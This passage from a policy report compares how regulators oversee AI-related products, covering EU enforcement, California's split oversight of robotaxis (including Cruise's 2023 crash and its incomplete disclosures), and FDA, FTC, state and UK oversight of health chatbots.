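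The Commission is also a political body, which conducts the EU's trade policy while enforcing the AI Act and the DSA. Data-protection authorities, by contrast, are required by EU law to be independent of their governments. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, and asks whether the EU needs new rules more than enforcement of existing ones. The undecided Grok case does not prove that the pressure has worked, since ten months is short compared with the Irish authority's cases or the Commission's first case against X. But giving in to pressure would have wider effects at the Commission than at a national authority, because other national authorities could still act.

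Neither model of oversight is clearly faster. Italy got the quickest result by acting alone, and that result lasted because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. The Commission took two years over X's transparency failings, less than Ireland took in any of the three cases above, though the questions were probably simpler. A better test will come if a national authority sends the AI Office a request about an image generator under the new ban, since that would start the four-month deadline and show how quickly the office is willing to take a position.

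## Robotaxis in California, divided between federal and state regulators

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives, with no human at the wheel. Three agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates vehicle design and acts on defects. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses limousine operators, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

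This division dates from when every car had a human driver. The federal government has set safety standards for vehicles since the 1960s, while the states license drivers. In a robotaxi, the software is both the driver and part of the vehicle, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

### What each body can demand and stop

| Body | What it can demand | What it can order or stop |
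|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Crash reports, and records and answers during an investigation | Recalls and fines, but it issues no permit that it could withdraw |
| DMV | Test records and evidence that the cars are safe | Driverless operation in California, by suspending a permit at once |
| Utilities commission | Copies of the reports that DMV rules require, and data on rides | Passenger service, by suspending a permit; it can also impose fines |
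| Cities | Little without the state's help | Nothing directly, though they can object to the state agencies or sue |

NHTSA sets standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. It does not approve cars before they go on sale. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2023 the first report was due within a day, and in 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days.

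The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for *deployment*, which opens a service to the public. It can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) says that a suspension has no set length. A company can ask for a hearing, but its cars stay off the road while it waits.

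A company needs a DMV permit before it can offer driverless rides, and under the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* it must also show that it follows the commission's rules for charter carriers. If the DMV suspends the permit, the company loses the right to offer driverless rides. Even after the DMV reinstates the permit, the commission can keep the company from offering them, as it pointed out in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

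Cities do not issue robotaxi permits. San Francisco had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before letting them expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, to charge for rides at all hours. The city attorney asked the commission to pause the decision because the cars were interfering with emergency crews, buses and street workers. A week after the vote, the DMV, a separate state agency, ordered Cruise to halve its fleet of 300 cars while it investigated several incidents, including a crash with a fire truck, according to CalMatters (2023).

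A bill to give cities more power over robotaxis failed in 2024. Since July 2026, a law passed the same year as that bill's failure has allowed police officers to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

### Cruise's collision of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car started moving again to pull over, with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

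The next day is unusually well documented because Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to reconstruct it. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators, so their report is better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew than of what officials saw.

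Cruise left a voicemail for the DMV at 12:45 a.m. and texted the utilities commission a minute later. An engineer first described the dragging to colleagues at 3:45 a.m., so neither message could have mentioned it. More than a hundred employees attended meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. where the dragging came up, and by 6:28 Cruise had a 45-second video of it from nine cameras. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. The staff who briefed officials planned to play the video and wait for questions, without raising the dragging themselves.

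| Time on 3 October | Who heard from Cruise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | The video played over a poor connection, and nobody discussed the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video kept freezing, and Cruise did not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which footage played |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Utilities commission | Cruise described the crash by phone and left out the dragging |
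| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise sent the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise filed its written crash report, which left out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video played several times, and officials asked why the car had moved |

Cruise's staff knew that the dragging mattered, and called it the "biggest issue candidly" in notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. A search of the presenter's computer could not confirm or refute this. The lawyers thought Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video over a bad connection, but should have told the DMV what had happened regardless.

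The utilities commission's account also differs from Cruise's. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), an analyst at the commission, swore that Cruise did not offer her any footage and told her the car had stopped immediately. The Cruise employee who made the call remembered offering footage, and internal messages from later that month support his account.

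A DMV spokeswoman told CalMatters that the agency learned of the dragging from NHTSA. The DMV probably knew by 10 October, when it asked Cruise for footage that ran until the police arrived. At about the same time, Cruise sent NHTSA its second written report, in which it said it had no updates. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a longer video that lacked the clearest camera angles. Officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. The commission had asked for video on 5 October and given Cruise two weeks to reply. It received the full video on the last day, 19 October.

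NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a companion order, it suspended the permit for driverless testing. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but to get its permits back it had to answer a list of questions and hand over everything it had given NHTSA. Within days it also paused its driverless cars in other states, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles to change their software.

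### The penalties

The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). This was the maximum fine, and more than the $75,000 Cruise had first offered. The city's transport agency wanted an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for (SFist, 2024).

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* because its first two crash reports had left out the dragging. Two months later it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Under the deal, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors suspended the case for three years and Cruise paid $500,000.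 That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, while SFist reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million. NHTSA and the prosecutors penalized Cruise partly for the same omission. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

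### Where the division caused delay and where it helped

NHTSA had the full video 16 hours after the collision but had no permit to suspend. The DMV, which could suspend Cruise's permits, received the video ten days later. Cruise's driverless service continued for 22 days after the collision. The division between agencies explains only part of that time, since NHTSA took 13 days to open an investigation after receiving the video, and the DMV took 11 days to act after receiving it.

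The arrangement for sharing files also failed. The utilities commission depends on copies of the reports that companies send the DMV. But Cruise decided that it did not have to send the DMV a written report on this crash, because it read the DMV's collision form as applying only to cars on testing permits, and this car was on a deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, the DMV required a fuller crash report for a test car than for one in public service, and there was no report to copy to the commission.

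Members of the public also had trouble reporting problems. 404 Media found from city emails that NHTSA's complaint form required a vehicle identification number, which a pedestrian cannot get from a passing robotaxi. Two of the four incidents in NHTSA's investigation had appeared only on social media.

As a second regulator, NHTSA provided the decisive check, because without it the DMV might have learned of the dragging much later. NHTSA could mention the dragging freely, whereas the European Commission's teams need a company's consent to reuse evidence under another law. The footage may have been harder to share. NHTSA's request for it was labeled "CBI", the agency's usual abbreviation for confidential business information, and the DMV had to get its copy from Cruise.

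Having several regulators gave less protection than one might expect, because all of them depended on Cruise for the facts. The same engineer presented the video at all four meetings, and his internet connection failed in most of them. City officials had the least power over Cruise but were the first to question it about the dragging, because the connection held during their meeting.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

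Waymo's cars have since come under both federal and state orders. NHTSA documented them driving past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop signs in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix by 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A growing fleet could account for some of the increase in incidents, but the fix had not ended the problem.

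Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

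Days after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, one for cars driving in closed freeway lanes and one for their behavior at junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 cars, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its safety work and said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

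The company was still developing a fix for that fault when it filed the recall. A recall requires a company to correct a defect but does not by itself take the cars off the road in the meantime. The DMV's ban took the cars off California's freeways, five months after a federal recall for a similar fault, but had no effect in other states.

### Tesla's service with a driver

Tesla began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat and Tesla's driver-assistance software switched on. At the time it had a charter permit from the utilities commission for cars with human drivers, and a DMV permit to test automated cars with a safety driver. It had no DMV permit for driverless testing or deployment, and the commission had not authorised it to carry passengers in automated cars. A month earlier it had opened a service in Austin, Texas, with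 an employee in the passenger seat.

In Tesla's service, California law treats the employee as the driver and the software as an aid. The rules for driverless cars therefore don't apply, and neither state agency has to assess how well the software drives. The arrangement is lawful and may be safe, but passengers could easily believe they are riding in a state-approved robotaxi.

Other regulators can still examine the software. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The DMV used its power over Tesla's licences to make and sell cars to challenge the company's advertising. A judge found in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla avoided a suspension by dropping the name from its marketing in California.

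### Who reviews the driving software

No federal standard covers how well software drives. If a robotaxi has ordinary controls and meets the standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, its maker needs no federal permission to put it on the road. The DMV reviews each deployment application, but it relies on the company's own test results and the company's certification that the cars are safe and can obey traffic law. The utilities commission then relies on the DMV's permit.

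None of the three agencies has to test the software itself, which is a gap in the sense used here even though all three regulate the service. The DMV's first draft of its deployment rules, in 2015, would have required a test by an outside organisation, but the DMV dropped this requirement before the rules took effect in 2018. In Europe, by contrast, an AI medical device needs a notified body's assessment before sale.

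An outside test would probably have missed the fault in Cruise's software. Cruise said that neither its own simulations nor the main industry test programmes had included a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. California required driverless cars to be able to reach a low-risk state, and Cruise chose the pull-over manoeuvre and presented it as its way of doing so. No regulator had to check what the manoeuvre would do to someone under the car. Waymo's trouble with school buses would be easier to test for, because buses stop to let children off every school day and a tester could stage the scene in a car park.

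Robotaxi software also changes after the permit is issued, and cars have no equivalent of the fixed harvest point at which one agency hands cultured meat to another. The closest thing to continuing review was NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, which required a summary of every material software update, along with known traffic violations and the company's safety measures, at least every 90 days for two years. But the settlement bound only Cruise, and the summaries were due after the updates had gone out.

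The DMV proposed stricter rules in April 2025. Companies would have to complete a minimum number of test miles at each stage before moving to the next, and to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe enough. The company would still write this document, but the DMV could check it for gaps. The proposal would also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, routes or speeds without suspending the whole permit. The freeway ban on Waymo was a restriction of this kind.

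### One national rule or fifty

Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. NHTSA has no standard for driving software, so states have considerable room to regulate it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems but left them control of registration, licensing and traffic law. The Senate's version stalled. In early 2026, House members reused the name for a bill that would combine a similar bar on state regulation with a federal requirement for a safety case.

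The industry argues that a car should not need different software or new permits each time it crosses a state line. Few states could hire enough engineers to judge the software, so fifty separate reviews could produce a lot of paperwork and little scrutiny. Companies also argue that robotaxis crash less than human drivers and, if so, every delay leads to more deaths. This is their strongest argument, but it depends on the safety record of each company's cars, which a permit system is supposed to check.

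State officials reply that licensing drivers has always been their job, and that NHTSA mostly acts after a defect has appeared. If Congress removed state permits before NHTSA had a standard for driving software, a company might be able to deploy driverless cars without anyone's approval.

The California cases support the states' argument about speed. The DMV ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road nine days before the company filed its recall, and it took Waymo off the freeways before the November recalls. The cases also support the industry's argument about reach. Cruise's cars in Arizona and Texas could have kept running after California's order, but the company chose to pause them. The school-bus incidents that NHTSA documented were in Georgia and Texas, where the California DMV has no authority.

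A national standard for the software could leave states the power to take a dangerous fleet off their roads, but the law would have to define that power carefully. The DMV suspended Cruise partly because of how its car behaved after the impact and partly because the company had withheld information. If federal law had barred states from regulating performance, as the 2017 bill would have, Cruise could have argued that only NHTSA could judge the car's behavior. The second reason would have been harder to challenge, but it applies only when a company has withheld something.

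## Health chatbots, where intended use decides which regulator acts

Tesla avoided California's rules for driverless cars by keeping an employee in the driver's seat. The maker of a health chatbot can often avoid FDA review just by describing the product differently, because the FDA's authority depends largely on how the maker intends the product to be used.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and mood. One user writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning, and another that he has hardly slept for a week and sees no point in getting up. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model and would give them the same answers whether the company sold it as a wellness companion or as a treatment. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists consumers'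 use of such chatbots for health questions as a hazard.

### How the FDA infers a maker's purpose

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. FDA regulations define this intention as *objective intent*, which the agency can infer from the product's advertisements, sales talk, design and distribution. Within the FDA, the device centre would handle the chatbot, since software cannot be a drug.

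The 2016 exclusion for decision-support software does not help a chatbot for the public, because it covers only software for health professionals who can check the reasons behind each recommendation. But Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Between clear wellness products and clear devices, the FDA has a list of software that may legally be a device but that it chooses not to regulate. The company's choice of words could therefore put the chatbot in any of three positions:

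| What the company claims | How the FDA would probably treat the chatbot |
|---|---|
| "Helps you relax and manage everyday stress" | A wellness product, with no review |
| "Helps people with diagnosed depression practise their coping skills" | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules |
| "Treats depression" or "tells you what is causing your chest pain" | A device, which normally needs FDA authorisation before sale |

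A disclaimer does not settle whether the FDA can regulate a health chatbot. OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that such statements are not enough to avoid FDA regulation, particularly as OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask its original model about their health. The regulation on intended use supports this argument because it lets the FDA consider design and circumstances as well as claims. But courts have mostly relied on what sellers claimed, and the same article notes that the FDA leaves most health chatbots unregulated.

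Choosing the medical route can put a chatbot maker at a disadvantage. Woebot Health, which had sought FDA authorisation for a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were a large part of the reason. General-purpose chatbots that made no medical claims stayed on the market.

### The other American regulators and their limits

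Four other kinds of authority can act on the chatbot, and none of them has to approve it before release.

| Authority | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive claims and unfair practices, including misuse of health data | Acts mostly after the fact, and has little power over charities |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Privacy and security of patient records | Covers only care providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and their contractors |
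| State medical boards | Conduct of licensed doctors | Most have little power over a software company |
| State attorneys general | Breaches of state consumer, privacy and chatbot laws | Act only within their own states, with powers that vary |

Of the regulators' limits, users are least likely to know about HHS's. If a hospital offers its patients the chatbot, the company becomes the hospital's contractor and must protect what they type under federal health-privacy rules, but those rules do not apply if patients download the chatbot themselves. The FTC covers part of this gap. In 2023 it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence unless it has broken a specific rule.

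Its limited authority over charities matters too. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shut down its chatbot after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. The California State Assembly used the chatbot as a case study in a paper on generative AI in health care.

### The agreement on advertising and labelling

The FDA and the FTC both have power over false claims about medical devices. Since 1971 they have divided the work by a written agreement. The FTC takes the lead on the truth of device advertising, and the FDA takes the lead on *labelling*, which covers the label and any material that accompanies the product. The agencies appoint officials to keep in touch, and both will bring proceedings against the same company only in unusual cases. Congress later gave the FDA power over advertising for certain restricted devices.

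The agreement does not require the FTC to wait for the FDA to classify a product. In 2015 the FTC took action against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, who claimed the apps could judge from a photograph whether a mole might be melanoma. The apps closely resembled medical devices, but the FTC needed to show only that the sellers lacked evidence for their claims.

A chatbot makes the line between advertising and labelling harder to draw. The Supreme Court held in 1948 that leaflets can be labelling even if the seller ships them separately from the product, so a web page explaining how to use the chatbot might qualify. The FTC would oversee a television advertisement. But if a user asks, "Can you treat my depression?" and the chatbot answers yes, the answer is both part of the product's operation and a claim about it. The 1971 agreement has no rule for this case, so the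 two agencies would have to decide which of them should act.

### One chatbot under two claims

The company could release the same software under either of two slogans. The table shows, in each case, who would review it first and who could act if the man who sees no point in getting up came to harm.

| | "Helps you manage everyday stress" | "Treats depression" |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, before release | No review | Reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness, unless it has waived this |
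| Other authorities, before release | No review | No review, though some states forbid the service |
| FDA, after harm | Must first show that the real purpose is medical | Can require injury reports, press for a recall or go to court |
| FTC, after harm | Can act on false claims or unfair practices | The same, in coordination with the FDA |
| HHS, after harm | Can act on privacy only if a care provider or insurer supplied the chatbot | The same |
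| Medical board, after harm | Can discipline a doctor who used it carelessly | The same, and can often refer a case of unlicensed practice to prosecutors |
| Attorney general, after harm | Can use consumer law and any chatbot law | The same, plus any state ban on AI therapy |
| The user or his family | Can sue | Can sue, though the FDA's strictest form of approval bars some claims |

If the company sells the chatbot under the wellness slogan, no regulator checks before release whether it recognises a suicidal user or tells a woman with chest pain to call an ambulance. This is a gap in the sense used here, and the company controls its size, because a company that promises less faces less testing even if people use the product in the same way. Oxitec could also choose its regulator through its claim about mosquitoes, but both claims led to a federal review, while the chatbot's maker can choose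 a claim that leads to none.

The gap is harder to justify than the one for engineered mosquitoes, because people rely on chatbots for advice, including whether they need a doctor. Only the company can see how often they ask, because no regulator routinely inspects the conversation logs.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on both wellness products and decision-support software in January 2026. The wellness revision mainly gave more leeway to wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as the maker offers them only for wellness. The FDA also said in the decision-support guidance that it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. Neither revision requires anyone to test a wellness chatbot. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom had already added a generative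 AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said it needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive.

In November 2025, the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health, using the example of a chatbot that treats depression. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee's members wanted evidence on how such a chatbot would handle suicidal thoughts and when it would bring in a human. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also recommended measures against the harms of chatbots that people use as therapists. But a treatment claim no longer guarantees that the FDA will review a product first. MedTech Dive reports that a newer FDA pilot, TEMPO, exempts participants from authorisation before sale while they collect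 data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on a different way of reviewing generative AI devices. Under its discussion paper, the level of scrutiny would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot an error.

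The paper also raises the idea of assessing competence, loosely based on how medical schools and hospitals judge doctors. The law firm Katten describes two stages, tests against benchmarks and then confirmation in clinical use. The symptom chatbot might first be tested on several thousand written cases of chest pain, then studied for what it tells real patients. For software that can answer almost any question, this is more suitable than testing one narrow function. The analogy with doctors is imperfect, though, because a model that recognises a heart attack in one description may miss it in another, which a doctor seldom does.

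The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), and it contains 26 questions for the public. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A competence test would apply only to products that already count as devices, so it alone would not close the gap for wellness chatbots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but insists that "device" should not cover software outside the legal definition.

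In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking, although the FTC can use what it learns to open cases.

States have gone furthest, and their laws draw the boundary in different places:

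- Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025 unless a licensed professional provides it, and limits how professionals may use AI. The ban does not cover public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.
- Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide professional mental-health care.
- Utah's rules on disclosure and user data apply if the company offers therapy or if a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot provides it.
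- California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whatever the company claims. Another California law bars AI from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, and lets the licensing boards enforce it.

The Illinois and Nevada laws have largely the same weakness as federal oversight, because a company can avoid them by not using the word "therapy". Utah's test is harder to avoid because it also depends on what users would reasonably think. California's companion law would do the most to help the man who sees no point in getting up, but it covers chatbots that offer something like a relationship, so it may not cover a plain symptom checker.

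### Whether wider FDA control would reach the practice of medicine

Judging a chatbot as one judges a doctor strengthens the old objection that the FDA is regulating medical practice. States license doctors, and Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with a practitioner's decision to use a legally sold device for any condition. If the FDA decided whether software was competent to advise patients, it would do much the same work as a state medical board. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. States have begun to use their own authority. In January 2026, Utah waived state rules to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions.

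Supporters of FDA control can reply that Congress protected practitioners and their patients, and that a chatbot is not a practitioner and has no licence for a board to withdraw. The FDA would be judging a product, as it did in 2018 when it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. A federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in 2014 when it let the FDA regulate a stem-cell mixture that doctors made from their patients' own tissue, although the doctors called their procedure the practice of medicine.

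The reply is convincing for a chatbot that a company sells to the public nationwide. It is weaker for a model that a hospital builds for its own doctors, who remain responsible for each patient. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, so that it is neither regulated as a commercial device nor left unregulated. Wider control would also have to leave room for general health information, such as a medical encyclopaedia, which is not a device. The FDA would need to explain when a chatbot's answer becomes personal enough to count as a device.

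### Four regulators in Britain

Britain also starts from the maker's purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device only if the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, which the agency judges from the labelling, instructions and promotional material. Three other bodies may be involved:

| Body | What it does | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
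| MHRA | Regulates medical devices | A chatbot without a medical purpose |
| Care Quality Commission | Inspects care providers in England | A chatbot that people download for themselves |
| National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) | Assesses whether a treatment or technology is useful to the National Health Service (NHS) | A chatbot that the NHS does not buy |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Enforces data-protection law | Bad medical advice that involves no misuse of data |

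Britain differs most from the United States in its privacy regulator, whose powers cover companies that sell wellness chatbots directly to the public as well as hospitals. At least one body can therefore always examine how such a company handles what users type. The gap in oversight of medical accuracy is much the same in both countries. In the European Union, too, the maker's intended purpose decides whether software is a medical device.

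### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical AI. NICE, the Care Quality Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office sit on its expert committee. After a pilot with four companies, the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

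One of the seven resembled the chatbot in this example. Numan, a digital healthcare company, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and planned to let it explain users' own blood tests. At a workshop in February 2026, regulators, clinicians and developers discussed when this would make Nu a medical device. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that context caused most of the difficulty. Telling users to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but participants thought the same words might be medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug. Reviewed blood results, a memory of past conversations and advice for a particular condition each seemed low-risk, but together they made the coach look like a medical device.

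Participants also judged purpose differently when faced with a realistic product. In the abstract, they treated disclaimers and careful wording as good evidence of purpose, but with a realistic product they relied far more on what it did. They still thought that "You may have this disease" sounded less like medical advice than "You have this disease". A rule based on that distinction would be risky, because a frightened user may act on either sentence. Under the MHRA's own account of *direct diagnosis*, which affects a device's risk class, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to qualify when the user is not a professional.

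The Airlock's best evidence on drift came from TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Without active safeguards, about 39% of notes from real consultations showed signs of content outside the tool's stated purpose, such as suggestions that went beyond recording. Safeguards reduced this to 20%. One safeguard, built to stop users manipulating the model, worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate it. These figures cover one company's product and count possible breaches rather than harm. But they show that a model can go beyond its intended use while its maker's stated purpose stays the same.

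The MHRA has since confirmed in guidance that some tools that only transcribe and summarise consultations are not medical devices. The MHRA would not be checking those products for the drift that the Airlock measured.

Participants also warned that safeguards may drive users from a regulated chatbot that refuses to go beyond its purpose to a general-purpose one that answers everything. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, and suggested that makers of borderline products publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a device. The MHRA could not enforce such statements, because the products would be outside its powers.

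Woodnewton, an outside evaluator, found that companies and experts valued the scheme but complained most consistently about the lack of clear guidance and policy changes from it. Technical experts thought the six-month engagement was too short and preferred six to twelve months for testing. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

### What the National Commission recommends on who leads

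The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. More than 12,000 people contributed. HTN (2026) reported that 65% of industry respondents called the current rules restrictive, while 77% of public respondents called them too loose.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. As HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises them, they do not put one regulator in charge. They describe a "shared-responsibility model", with distinct duties for manufacturers, care providers, professionals and regulators:

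- The MHRA would keep the product. It would update the definition of a medical device, look again at devices that makers register themselves, and get stronger powers, including fines.
- The health department would bring the relevant bodies together so that patients can get redress after poor care, and help to write a toolkit for hospitals adopting AI.
- Contracts between manufacturers and care providers would set out which of them controls each risk.

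The MHRA would also introduce staged authorisations. A new model would start under close supervision and gain wider permission as evidence accumulated, an approach that MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, reports another recommendation, that the agency consider regulating software by its function. That could help with products like Nu, whose functions can expand beyond the maker's description.

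The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English health care, welcomed the sharing of responsibility and said that managing the safety of AI is not the job of any one organisation. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from a University of Cambridge programme, gives a good reason for this. Even a safe system can be used badly, so a hospital has to ask whether its own staff are using it safely for the purpose at hand.

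That reasoning works better for a chatbot used in a hospital than for one on someone's phone. When the NHS buys the chatbot, a contract allocates the risks, an inspectorate can visit the provider and a clinician can notice mistakes. When someone downloads the same chatbot at home, only the maker and the user are involved, and sharing responsibility between them does little for the user. The recommendation that matters most for that user is the new definition of a medical device, because it determines whether the MHRA has any power over the chatbot.
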